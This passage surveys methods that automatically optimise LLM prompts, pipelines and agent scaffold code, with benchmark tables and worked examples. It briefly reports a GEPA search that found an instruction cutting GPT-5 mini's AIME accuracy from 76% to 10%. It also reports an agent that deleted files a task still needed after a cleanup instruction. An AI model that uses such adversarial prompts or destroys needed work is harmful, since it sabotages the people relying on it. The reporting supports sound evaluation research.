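Text that an optimiser cannot edit can limit its results. In a flower-classification task from these experiments, the seed prompt accidentally misspelt a label as "versicolour". Tuning the examples alone reached 58.7% with the misspelling and 94.1% without it. An optimiser that could also rewrite the instruction recovered some of the loss, reaching 68.7%. A flaw in the program can similarly limit an optimiser that edits only the prompts.

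### Written feedback in TextGrad

TextGrad replaces the bare score with written criticism. In a program where one call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer, a third call reads the answer and its evaluation and explains how the answer could be better. A fourth reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how the prompt should change. A fifth then rewrites the prompt. In a larger program, TextGrad passes criticism backwards along every connection between steps, using at most one extra call per connection. Text that feeds into several steps receives criticism from all of them.

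The name comes from the gradients used to train neural networks, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as a metaphor. Following a model's advice is not guaranteed to raise the score.

In one example, the model scored 77.8% on a set of reasoning questions with a prompt to think step by step. After tuning, the prompt was to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total, and the model scored 91.9%. The new prompt describes a small procedure, although the program still makes a single call.

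### GEPA

GEPA combines written feedback with a different way of choosing which candidate to improve. It splits the training tasks into a feedback set, used to develop new prompts, and a selection set, used to score candidates. The candidate pool starts with only the seed program. GEPA then repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of runs.

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its prompts by taking the program's steps in turn.
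2. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the traces, the scores and any text from the scorer, such as a compiler error or a failed rubric.
3. Give the prompt and this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the changed candidate on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on every task in the selection set.

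At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. An optional merge step combines prompts from different lines of descent, for example by taking the first step's prompt from one candidate and the second step's prompt from another.

When GEPA chooses a candidate in step 1, it treats each selection task as a separate objective. Suppose there are four tasks. Candidate A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, candidate B solves tasks 1 and 2, and candidate C solves only task 4. A dominates B, so GEPA drops B. A has the best score on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. A search that always improved the candidate with the best average would never return to C, and would lose whatever C's prompt does right on task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, always choosing the best average raised the mean score by 6.1 points,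 and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

The resulting prompts can be long and specific. In a question-answering program that searches for documents twice, the seed prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. GEPA changes only the prompts, so it could not have added a third search.

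Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The table gives test scores with Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, IFBench tests instruction following, PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without leaking private data, and the last two benchmarks test mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
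|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average is about six points above GRPO's, and nearly all of that lead comes from the two document-search tasks. The two are almost level on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO leads by six points on AIME-2025, though that is fewer than two of the 30 problems per run. A possible explanation is that instructions help most when a program has conventions the model can't infer, and less when the reasoning itself is hard.

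The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure counts only the runs GEPA took to find its best prompt on IFBench, which was 678 against GRPO's 24,000. GEPA's complete searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs, depending on the benchmark, or 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates rather than to produce feedback.

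With GPT-4.1 mini as the target model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. Prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B scored 62.0 when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, so most of the gain carried over to the new model. The merge step was less reliable, adding about a point to the average with GPT-4.1 mini but cutting the IFBench score with Qwen3 8B to 28.2, well below the untuned program's score.

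Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to find an instruction that would lower GPT-5 mini's accuracy without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut the score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. Changing only the wording of a prompt can therefore lower a score substantially.

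### Text, components or full code

Comparisons between prompt optimisers can't show how much a fixed program limits performance, because they all keep the program fixed. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that can edit different parts of an agent, using the same five interactive benchmarks, which cover customer service, household chores in a text world, crafting, web shopping and science experiments. SkillOpt edits only a document of advice for the agent. AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) edits predefined components such as prompts, tools and memory. Meta-Harness (the search by Lee and colleagues), DGM-H (DGM-Hyperagents) and ADIAS itself can rewrite all of the agent's code. DGM-H can also edit its own improvement procedure, and ADIAS keeps a running list of recurring failures and the repairs it has tried. The baseline was a handcrafted agent loop with memory.

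DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the proposer and the target model, and every search ran for ten rounds of 15 training episodes each. The search tokens in the table are those the optimiser used on τ-Bench and ALFWorld, excluding tokens used to run the candidates.

| Method | What it can edit | τ-Bench | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average | Search tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
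| Handcrafted | Nothing | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 | – |
| SkillOpt | Text | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| AHE | Components | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 53.9 | 4.4 and 3.9 |
| Meta-Harness | Full code | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 40.0 | 3.1 and 4.0 |
| DGM-H | Full code | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 62.6 | 4.7 and 3.2 |
| ADIAS | Full code | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 78.4 | 8.1 and 6.3 |

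Going from text to components raised the average by 33.5 points and used about four times as many search tokens. Going from components to full code had no consistent effect. Two of the full-code methods beat AHE on average, but Meta-Harness did worse than AHE on all five benchmarks. Its results also varied more. Over three complete searches on ALFWorld, its test scores averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 19.2, compared with 81.1 and 2.4 for AHE. Jiang and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off in which a space that can express more designs is harder to search. Good designs may be very rare among all possible changes to a program, and ten rounds may be too few to find one.

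How a method searches mattered as much as the space it searches. When Jiang and colleagues replaced ADIAS's list of failures with a raw archive of earlier candidates, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 88.8 to 52.7, even though the optimiser could still edit the same code.

This table is a harsh test of text-only editing, which does very badly in it. ADIAS starts from an agent that makes a single model call, and Jiang and colleagues attribute SkillOpt's zero on ALFWorld to its inability to add the memory that the task needs. Changing the target model didn't help, as SkillOpt scored between 12.5 and 15.6 on τ-Bench with four different models. The experiment shows that text can't make up for a missing component. No method started from the handcrafted agent, which already had memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well text tuning would have done there.

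There are also reasons for caution about the ranking of the full-code methods, which comes from the paper that proposes ADIAS. Without its initial search for public information about each benchmark, ADIAS averaged 72.9 on three benchmarks, only a little above DGM-H's 68.3. Meta-Harness had a weaker proposer than the Claude Opus 4.6 used in its original experiments, and far fewer candidates than the usual 60. The τ-Bench test set has only 32 tasks, and DGM-H's agent scored 59.4 on one pass and 43.8 on the next. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, ADIAS scored 81.7 and was the only automated method to beat the handcrafted agent, which scored 68.7.

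### Where the boundary blurs

The split between $\Pi$ and $C$ is less clear in practice than in theory, because a long prompt can describe a procedure for the model to carry out. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* tested this by rewriting the logic of three existing scaffolds as plain text, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target model. For one of them, 60,100 tokens of code became 2,900 tokens of prose. Given to the model as an ordinary prompt, the text scored 77.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.0% for the original code. The text and code scored 57.3% and 36.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 47.9% and 47.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A special runtime that enforced the stages described in the text did no better than the plain prompt, scoring 73.0%, 53.9% and 46.3% on the same three benchmarks.

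The experiment shows that once a capable agent loop is in place, much of the remaining design can be written as text. The system still needed code. The prompts went into Codex CLI, which already has an agent loop and access to a terminal, and tests, parsers and sandboxing stayed in code because they have to work the same way every time. The Terminal-Bench comparison is also lopsided, since Lee and colleagues' search had written its code for Claude Opus 4.6.

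The fixed program therefore determines how much prompt tuning can achieve. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned a document of advice about one software library for the coding agent Claude Code. The share of tasks solved with Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.3% to 98.3%. They edited only text, as in SkillOpt, but the agent could already open files, run tests and try again.

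The same paper applies GEPA's search to code as well as prompts. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the search began with a ten-line agent that made one call to Gemini 3 Flash. It ended with an agent of more than 300 lines that infers a rule, writes code for it, tests the code on the puzzle's examples, makes up to two repairs, and falls back on a direct answer if the code fails. Test accuracy rose from 32.5% to 89.5%, and the search cost about $145. When the same system tuned only a system prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME-2025, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.0%. The two results involve different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much is gained by searching over code rather than prompts alone.

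In *optimize anything*, a conference abstract of the same work, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues call the division between prompt, code and agent search "artificial" because each improves a piece of text under a scoring function. That is right as a description of the algorithm. Detailed feedback also helps in both uses. In one prompt-tuning task, adding scores for separate aspects of the output raised the final result from 82.5 to 86.3. In writing code for graphics processors, 32.3% of programs were at least 10% faster than the baseline when the search used compiler errors and timing data, compared with 12.9% without them. This second case is hard to classify because the product is code but the search evolves the prompt used to generate it.

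A program with a missing bracket scores zero, whereas a clumsily worded prompt still runs, so Agrawal and colleagues added a step that repairs malformed code before each evaluation.

The remaining difference is mostly in what the program enforces. Code fixes how many calls there are, which tools exist, whether samples are independent and whether a check always runs. Prompt tuning can't change any of these when the fixed program is a single call or a rigid pipeline. If the program is an agent loop with a terminal, instructions can produce many of the same behaviours, but only as reliably as the model follows them. If a model carries out each of 20 instructed steps with probability 0.99, independently, it completes all 20 in 82% of runs, while a loop in code would not skip any.

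## How do methods search over pipelines built from fixed parts?

A search can change a program's structure without writing free-form code. A designer first lists building blocks, such as a model call that criticises an answer or a step that takes a vote. The search then selects which blocks to use, how many of each, and how to connect them. Because each candidate is a selection from a list, the search can use standard methods that would be hard to apply to arbitrary programs.

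The best-known systems of this kind date from 2024. Their scores, mostly on short questions and coding exercises, are outdated because they come from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Newer systems mostly either choose a different pipeline for each question or use coding agents to rewrite the whole scaffold. The older systems' search methods are still in use.

### Learning the connections in a graph

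*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang et al., 2024) describes a group of agents as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a model call or a web search, and an edge passes one node's output to another. The agents are fixed, and the search decides only which edges to add between them. With $d$ possible edges there are up to $2^d$ candidates, so 30 possible edges give up to about a billion.

GPTSwarm gives each possible edge a probability and learns those probabilities. To draw a graph, it goes through the edges in turn, adds edge $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, and skips any edge that would create a loop. In each round it draws $M$ graphs, scores them, and applies an update called REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning:

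$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat u(G_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat u(G_i)$ is the measured score of graph $G_i$, and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing it. The method differentiates only this probability, which has a known formula, so it doesn't need a gradient through the language model.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the search in the released code adjusts an unrestricted number $\ell_i$ for each edge and sets $\theta_i = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_i})$. The gradient for an edge is $1-\theta_i$ if the graph contains it and $-\theta_i$ if not. Suppose an edge starts at 50% and the search draws four graphs. Both graphs with the edge succeed, and so does one of the two without it. At a learning rate of 0.4, $\ell_i$ rises by $\frac{0.4}{4}(0.5+0.5-0.5)=0.05$,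 and the edge's probability rises to 51.2%. The failed graph contributes nothing because its score is zero. The search doesn't use traces either, so it can't take into account why a graph failed.

Zhuge and colleagues tested the method on small crosswords, with three kinds of agent and GPT-3.5-Turbo. After ten rounds of 20 graphs each, the share of correct words had risen from 46.5% to 57.5%. Random graphs with the same average number of edges scored 51.0%, so part of the gain came from having more connections. The remaining 6.5 points are about one standard error. Zhuge and colleagues also used the same 20 puzzles for tuning and evaluation, and they scored only the best solution each graph returned, much as pass@k does.

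In another test, half the agents deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The learned graph brought accuracy back up to that of a single honest agent, but no higher. A group of seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1 points, with an error margin of 1.1. The paper's best-known result, on a benchmark of general assistant tasks called GAIA, involved no optimisation.

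### Layers of operations

*Archon* (Saad-Falcon, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2024) arranges model calls in layers. The first layer generates answers. Later layers can criticise the answers, rank them and keep the best, fuse several into one, or check them by reasoning or with tests that a model writes. Fixed rules restrict the order of these steps. For example, a critic must come before the ranker or fuser that uses its comments. This leaves a handful of settings, such as the number of samples and the number of fusion layers, which give 9,576 legal configurations.

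Archon uses Bayesian optimisation to choose among configurations. It scores some at random, then uses a statistical model's predictions to pick the next one to test, as MIPRO does. This found the best configuration in 96.0% of searches. It needed 88.5% fewer evaluations than a greedy search that improved one setting at a time, and 90.4% fewer than random search. Larger initial random samples improved the predictions up to about 240 configurations, or 2.5% of the space. Greedy search could do about as well when the budget allowed fewer than 20 inference calls.

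Archon's accuracy is weaker evidence about scaffolds, because the search also chooses which language models to call. Its best designs beat leading models of the time by 15.1% on average, but they averaged 32 to 44 calls per question and could combine up to ten models. At equal budgets, combining eight different models generally worked better than sampling the best one repeatedly, so some of the gain came from the models. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fine-tunes the model during the search for a workflow, which makes it hard to credit the workflow alone.

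### Monte Carlo tree search over workflows

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games, grows a tree of positions by repeating four steps: select a promising position, expand it with a new move, evaluate the result, and pass that result back up the tree to guide later selections. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to workflows. Each point in its tree is a complete workflow that differs from its parent by one change. The workflows are built from blocks called operators, which include Ensemble (combine several answers), Review and Revise, Test, and Programmer (write and run code), connected by ordinary Python code.

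Suppose the search has scored three workflows. All scores in this example are invented. Workflow A is the blank template, which makes one model call and scores 60%. B adds an Ensemble step and scores 70%. C is B plus a step that rephrases the question, and it scores 66%.

Selection draws one workflow from the best few and the blank template. If there are $n$ of them with scores $s_i$, the probability of drawing workflow $i$ is

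$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))},$$

where $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term gives every workflow some chance, and the second favours high scores. With scores in percent, A has an 8% chance, B 72% and C 20%. (With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the same constants would make the three almost equally likely.) Suppose the draw picks B.

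To expand B, the proposer reads its code, a log of its wrong answers beside the expected ones, and a record of earlier changes to B. The record shows that rephrasing the question lowered the score from 70% to 66%. The log contains several arithmetic errors, so the proposer adds a Programmer step to do the calculations, producing workflow D.

Evaluation runs D five times on the validation tasks. It scores 73%, 75%, 74%, 72% and 76%, an average of 74%.

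The search backs up the result by noting in B's record that a Programmer step raised the score from 70% to 74%, and by adding D's score to the common list. In the next round, the chances of being drawn are 69% for D, 18% for B, 8% for C and 5% for A. If the search draws B again, the proposer will see which changes to B worked and which didn't.

The usual tree search algorithm for games scores each position by averaging the results of all later moves, and gives extra weight to rarely visited branches. AFlow does neither, and uses the tree mainly to organise the proposer's input.

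With GPT-4o-mini as the target model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the proposer, 20 rounds of search gave an average score of 80.3 on six benchmarks. A single call averaged 72.8, and the best hand-designed method, a vote over five answers, averaged 76.0. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without its predefined operators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The search still built something like an ensemble and scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% for the full system. But a single call already scored 92.7%, which left little room to measure whether the operators helped.

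In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), a 20-round AFlow search cost about $44 and produced a workflow that drafts, refines and verifies an answer. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses tree search, but applies it to skills, which are packages of instructions and files for an agent. It separates the search for a skill's structure from the refinement of its content.

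### Do prompts or structure matter more?

AFlow changes prompts and structure together, so its results don't show which produced the gains. *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MASS, which alternates between optimising prompts and optimising structure. The blocks have a fixed order, and a candidate structure is a short list of numbers, such as how many agents answer in parallel and how many rounds of reflection or debate follow.

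The search has three stages. The first uses MIPRO to tune the prompt of a single agent, then tunes the prompts in a minimal version of each block, such as two agents and a debater. It records each block's influence, which is the block's score divided by the single agent's. The second stage samples ten combinations of blocks, favouring those with more influence, and scores each combination three times on the validation tasks. The third tunes all the prompts in the best combination together.

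With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average score on eight tasks rose from 65.3 for one untuned agent to 78.8 after all the steps. By subtraction, tuning the single agent's prompt added two or three points. Moving from there to the best single block with tuned prompts added about 6, searching over combinations of blocks about 3, and the final round of prompt tuning about 2. Prompt tuning alone therefore added four or five points, and changes to structure alone added about three. The ablation doesn't show how much of the 6-point gain came from each, because that step changed both.

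The winning designs give better evidence. The table compares them with a vote over nine answers that uses an untuned prompt.

| Task | One call | Vote of nine, untuned | MASS | Structure that MASS chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 | Nine parallel agents |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 70.6 | 74.1 | 90.5 | Five parallel agents |
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 57.4 | 58.6 | 69.9 | Five parallel agents, one round of debate |
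| MBPP (short Python programs) | 68.3 | 69.5 | 86.5 | Four rounds of reflection, with code execution |

On MATH, MASS found almost the same structure as the untuned vote and scored 7.3 points higher, so the prompts must account for nearly all of that difference. On DROP, it used fewer agents and scored 16.4 points higher, although some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. On MBPP, execution probably mattered as well as the prompts, because reflection without running any code scored 63.7, below a single call. These results suggest that structure matters more, relative to prompts, when it brings in outside information than when it only repeats and combines the model's own answers.

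These figures come from one search per task and test sets of 100 or 200 questions. Scores for competing systems also vary widely between papers. ADAS, which searches over free-form code, scored 4.4 points higher than a single chain-of-thought call in tests by Zhou and colleagues, but 7.5 points lower in the AFlow paper's tests.

### A different pipeline for each question

The searches described so far return the same pipeline for every question or, in GPTSwarm's case, one distribution over graphs. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaAS, which learns to choose a pipeline for each question. A MaAS pipeline has up to four layers, built from a list of operators that includes a single call, a debate and a tool-using agent. At each layer, a small neural network scores the operators for the question, and MaAS selects them from the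 highest score down until their total score passes a threshold. One special operator ends the pipeline, so an easy question may use only one or two layers. This resembles the selective voter in the earlier example, except that MaAS learns which questions need more calls.

For each training question $q$ with correct answer $a$, MaAS draws four pipelines and gives pipeline $G_k$ the weight

$$m_k = \frac{p(a\mid q,G_k)}{\sum_i p(a\mid q,G_i)} - \lambda\,\frac{C(G_k;q)}{\sum_i C(G_i;q)},$$

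where $p$ measures success and $C$ is the token cost. It then shifts probability towards pipelines with high weights. The experiments used values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01. If two of the four pipelines succeed equally, each therefore gets a weight of about 0.5, and cost changes that by at most 0.01. A language model also reads the results and rewrites the operators' prompts, in the manner of TextGrad.

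With GPT-4o-mini, MaAS averaged 83.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 82.3 for AFlow. On MATH the two were half a point apart, but the search cost $3.38 for MaAS and $22.50 for AFlow, and running the test questions cost $0.42 and $1.66. Accuracy differed more on GAIA, where some questions need web searches and others need files. MaAS scored 20.7, GPTSwarm 16.3 and AFlow 8.0. This gap would be expected if choosing a pipeline for each question, as MaAS does, helps most when the questions differ.

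In the ablation, removing the early exit or the cost penalty changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points but raised the cost per question by 21% to 65%. Removing the rewriting of operators lowered accuracy on MATH from 51.8% to 48.2%. Choosing operators for each question therefore mainly saved money, while improving the operators raised accuracy, which fits the MASS results.

Other systems train a model to write the whole workflow on demand. ScoreFlow (2025) trains its generator on comparisons between better and worse workflows, and FlowReasoner (2025) uses reinforcement learning to produce a separate system for each query. Most of the computation then goes into training. The trained generator can design a pipeline without a new search, but it normally can't test that pipeline first because it has no answer key.

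*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a generator with fixed parts. A small network generates a sequence of symbols that represent either actions, such as reasoning or filtering, or connections, such as "in sequence" or "in parallel". A compiler checks the sequence as it grows and gives any illegal next symbol a probability of zero. For example, a command to join two agents is illegal until the sequence contains two agents.

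The reward combines correctness, cost, resistance to attack and freedom from internal failures. Training teaches the generator to produce each design with probability proportional to its reward. If only two designs existed, with rewards of 3 and 1, it would learn to produce them 75% and 25% of the time. The generator therefore continues to produce several good designs instead of converging on one. Yue and colleagues report that the method had the best results among 12 methods on four datasets and the smallest drop in performance under attack.

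### What a fixed list gains and loses

Searching over a short list of blocks takes little compute. On a mathematics task, MASS has five options for each of three blocks, or 125 combinations before it applies its limit on the number of agents. Scoring ten of them three times on 60 validation questions takes 1,800 pipeline runs. In the earlier example of equally good scaffolds, picking the winner from ten instead of sixty would also reduce the upward bias in the winner's score from about 2.3 standard errors to 1.5.

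Broken programs are rare when rules define the search space. GPTSwarm skips edges that form loops, Archon discards illegal orderings, and the AutoRAS compiler blocks illegal sequences one symbol at a time. AFlow gives up some of this protection by connecting its operators with free-form Python code. Zhou and colleagues could not get AFlow scores on two coding benchmarks because AFlow's scripts got stuck in infinite loops.

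A search over fixed parts can't find a mechanism that nobody listed. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining, fusing and ranking answers helped little. They then added steps that write and apply tests, which a search over only those earlier operations could not have invented. With these steps and more samples, GPT-4o solved 58 of 140 problems, up from 40.

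Including every possible block in the search space doesn't solve the problem either, because unhelpful blocks make the search harder. On HotpotQA, debate was the only block that improved on a single tuned agent. The others made no difference or lowered the score, and keeping them all in the search space worsened the final result.

Some newer systems let the list of parts change. *A²Flow* (2025) extends AFlow with operators that adapt to the task. In *Mimosa Framework*, Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build workflows for scientific computing from tools the system discovers when it runs. They report a 43.1% success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, higher than both a single agent and a fixed multi-agent design. They also found that the benefit of evolving the workflow depended on the target model.

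A fixed list of parts suits tasks whose useful steps people already know, such as answering questions or writing short programs with tests. It works less well for an agent that runs for hours in a terminal. That agent's success might depend most on a rule for when to save a working version and return to it, and Archon, AFlow and MASS have no block for such a rule.

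## How do methods search over arbitrary scaffold code?

If a candidate can be any program, the proposer can write a mechanism that the scaffold lacks, such as a rule for saving a working version and returning to it. Such a search has no list of blocks to sample from and no settings to fit a statistical model to, so its success depends on what the proposer writes. The methods below differ mainly in what the proposer can read before writing and whether the proposer or a formula chooses which earlier candidate to build on.

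### An archive of earlier designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced this kind of search under the name ADAS. Its algorithm, Meta Agent Search, gives the proposer a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles model calls and prompt formatting. A candidate is a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer.

1. Put known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, into an archive with their scores.
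2. Show the proposer the archive and ask for an interesting new design. The proposer describes the idea in words, writes the code, and reviews it twice to check that it is new.
3. Run the function on validation tasks. If it crashes, the proposer tries to repair it, up to five times.
4. Add the function and its score to the archive, and return to step 2.

The proposer looks for interesting designs as well as high-scoring ones because a mediocre design can contain an idea that later designs build on. In a search on ARC puzzles, the best candidate used a complex system of feedback from several simulated experts. The parts of this system first appeared separately in iterations 5, 11 and 12, in candidates that did not score especially well.

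In 2024, search with GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 as the target model produced large gains on two benchmarks. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, 30 iterations produced a scaffold with an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed scaffold and 69.1 for the prompt optimiser OPRO. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the scaffold found by search scored 53.4%, the best hand-designed scaffold 39.0% and OPRO 30.6%. On two harder question sets, the lead over hand-designed scaffolds was only three or four points, about the size of the margin of error. All of these tasks require a single answer, and the target model was weak even in 2024, so the results provide little evidence about current agents.

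The archive may not have helped the proposer. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the search on the same four question sets with three rules for which earlier designs the proposer was given. The final scaffold averaged 52.2 on test questions when the proposer was given every earlier design, 55.9 when it was given only the seven seed designs, and 55.2 when it was given the seven best designs so far. The third rule produced the best designs on the training questions, but that advantage disappeared on the test questions. Each figure averages only three searches, and results on a single question set could vary by seven or eight points between searches.

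One possible reason is that the archive contains code and scores but no record of what went wrong. Hu and colleagues had already suggested letting the proposer analyse the logs of each run, since a score leaves out most of the information in them.

### A coding agent with the full record

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, gives the proposer those logs. They are far too long for a prompt, so the search stores them as files and uses a coding agent as the proposer, which can read through them. In the original experiments, the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6.

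1. Evaluate the seed scaffolds on the search set. Save each one in its own directory, with its source code, scores and traces.
2. Start the coding agent with short instructions on where the files are and which ones it may change. It searches the directories with ordinary terminal commands, decides what to read, and writes one or more new candidates.
3. Check that each new program loads and has the right interface, and discard those that fail.
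4. Evaluate the remaining candidates on the search set and save their directories alongside the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations, then run the candidates on the Pareto frontier on the test set.

The proposer chooses which candidates to build on. It can edit the best one, combine several or start from scratch. In the mathematics experiment, the winning scaffold combined two lineages, one with better retrieval of solved geometry problems and the other with better retrieval of combinatorics problems. GEPA needs a separate merge step to do something similar with prompts.

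The proposer uses the record heavily. In a search on TerminalBench-2, it read a median of 82 files per iteration, of which 41% were source code, 40% traces and 6% score summaries. Lee and colleagues think this way of working became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

A typical search scores about 60 candidates over 20 iterations, but the mathematics search scored 109 and the text-classification search scored 40.

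In the text-classification task, labelled examples arrive one at a time, and the scaffold selects what to store and what to show the model when it classifies a new case. The three datasets involve predicting the criminal charge that fits a case, the disease that fits a set of symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a molecule. The chosen scaffold averaged 48.6% accuracy on the test sets, against 40.9% for ACE, one of the seeds, which added more than four times as many tokens to the prompt. Compared with ACE, it raised accuracy from 29% to 45% on criminal charges and from 77.8% to 86.8% on diseases, but lowered it from 16% to 14% on chemistry.

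The winning scaffold makes a single model call. Its prompt lists every possible label, then gives, for each label, the stored example most similar to the new case. It ends with pairs of very similar examples that have different labels, which help distinguish the labels. A smaller scaffold from the same search makes two short calls. The first call drafts an answer. The scaffold then retrieves five examples with the drafted label and five with other labels, and the second call uses them to keep or change the draft. This design scored 40.1%, nearly as high as ACE, while adding about an eighth as much text as the winning scaffold.

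Lee and colleagues also compared Meta-Harness with other search methods on the same task, using the same proposer model and number of evaluations. Best-of-N writes each candidate from the seed, independently of the others. OpenEvolve is an open-source evolutionary search in which a language model mutates programs. TTT-Discover uses a rule from tree search to choose which earlier solution to reuse. The table gives accuracy on the search set.

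| Search method | Median candidate (%) | Best candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Best-of-N | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Selection inflates the right-hand column, as in the earlier example of sixty equally good scaffolds, but it can't explain an 11-point lead in the median. Best-of-N uses no feedback, yet its best candidate beat those of GEPA and OpenEvolve. On this task, the search procedures of those two methods therefore added little to repeated sampling from a strong proposer. Lee and colleagues attribute their method's lead mostly to the raw traces, which they tested in an ablation.

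The results on TerminalBench-2 are weaker evidence. In the earlier table for Opus 4.6, the scaffold from the search scored 76.4%, and Terminus-KIRA, one of the search's two seeds, scored 74.7%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness scored 37.6%, and the next best agent, Goose, scored 35.5%. But the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, and each lead is about two tasks. Picking the best of several equally good candidates could easily produce a lead of that size.

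In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with separate tasks for search and testing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target model, the scaffold it found scored 50.5% on the 44 test tasks. Terminus 2 scored 50.9% and Terminus-KIRA 52.3%, so the search did not improve on these handmade scaffolds. The search used only 45 tasks, which may be too few for such a varied benchmark.

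### How one search found its best candidate

An appendix to the Meta-Harness paper describes ten iterations of a search on TerminalBench-2, using the proposer's notes. Terminus-KIRA, the starting point, scored 64.4% in this search.

The first candidate fixed two faults. Fragments of an internal marker were leaking into the terminal output that the model read, and the model sometimes got stuck in a loop without calling any tools. The candidate also had a new prompt with an instruction to clean up before finishing. It scored 58.9%. The second candidate kept these changes and removed a confirmation step that seemed to make the agent check finished work repeatedly. It scored 57.8%.

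The proposer then compared the two failed candidates, which changed the control flow in different ways but shared the new prompt. In its notes, it attributed the failures to the cleanup instruction causing the agent to delete things the task still needed. The third candidate therefore restored the original prompt and kept only the two fixes from the first. It scored 63.3%, which recovered most of the loss but was still slightly below the starting point.

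These scores match 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 runs. A difference of five runs is about as large as the random error, so the scores alone could not have shown that the prompt was to blame, and they do not show that the two fixes helped. The diagnosis was plausible because it drew on both the scores and the traces. A method given only the scores would have had no basis for separating the prompt from the fixes.

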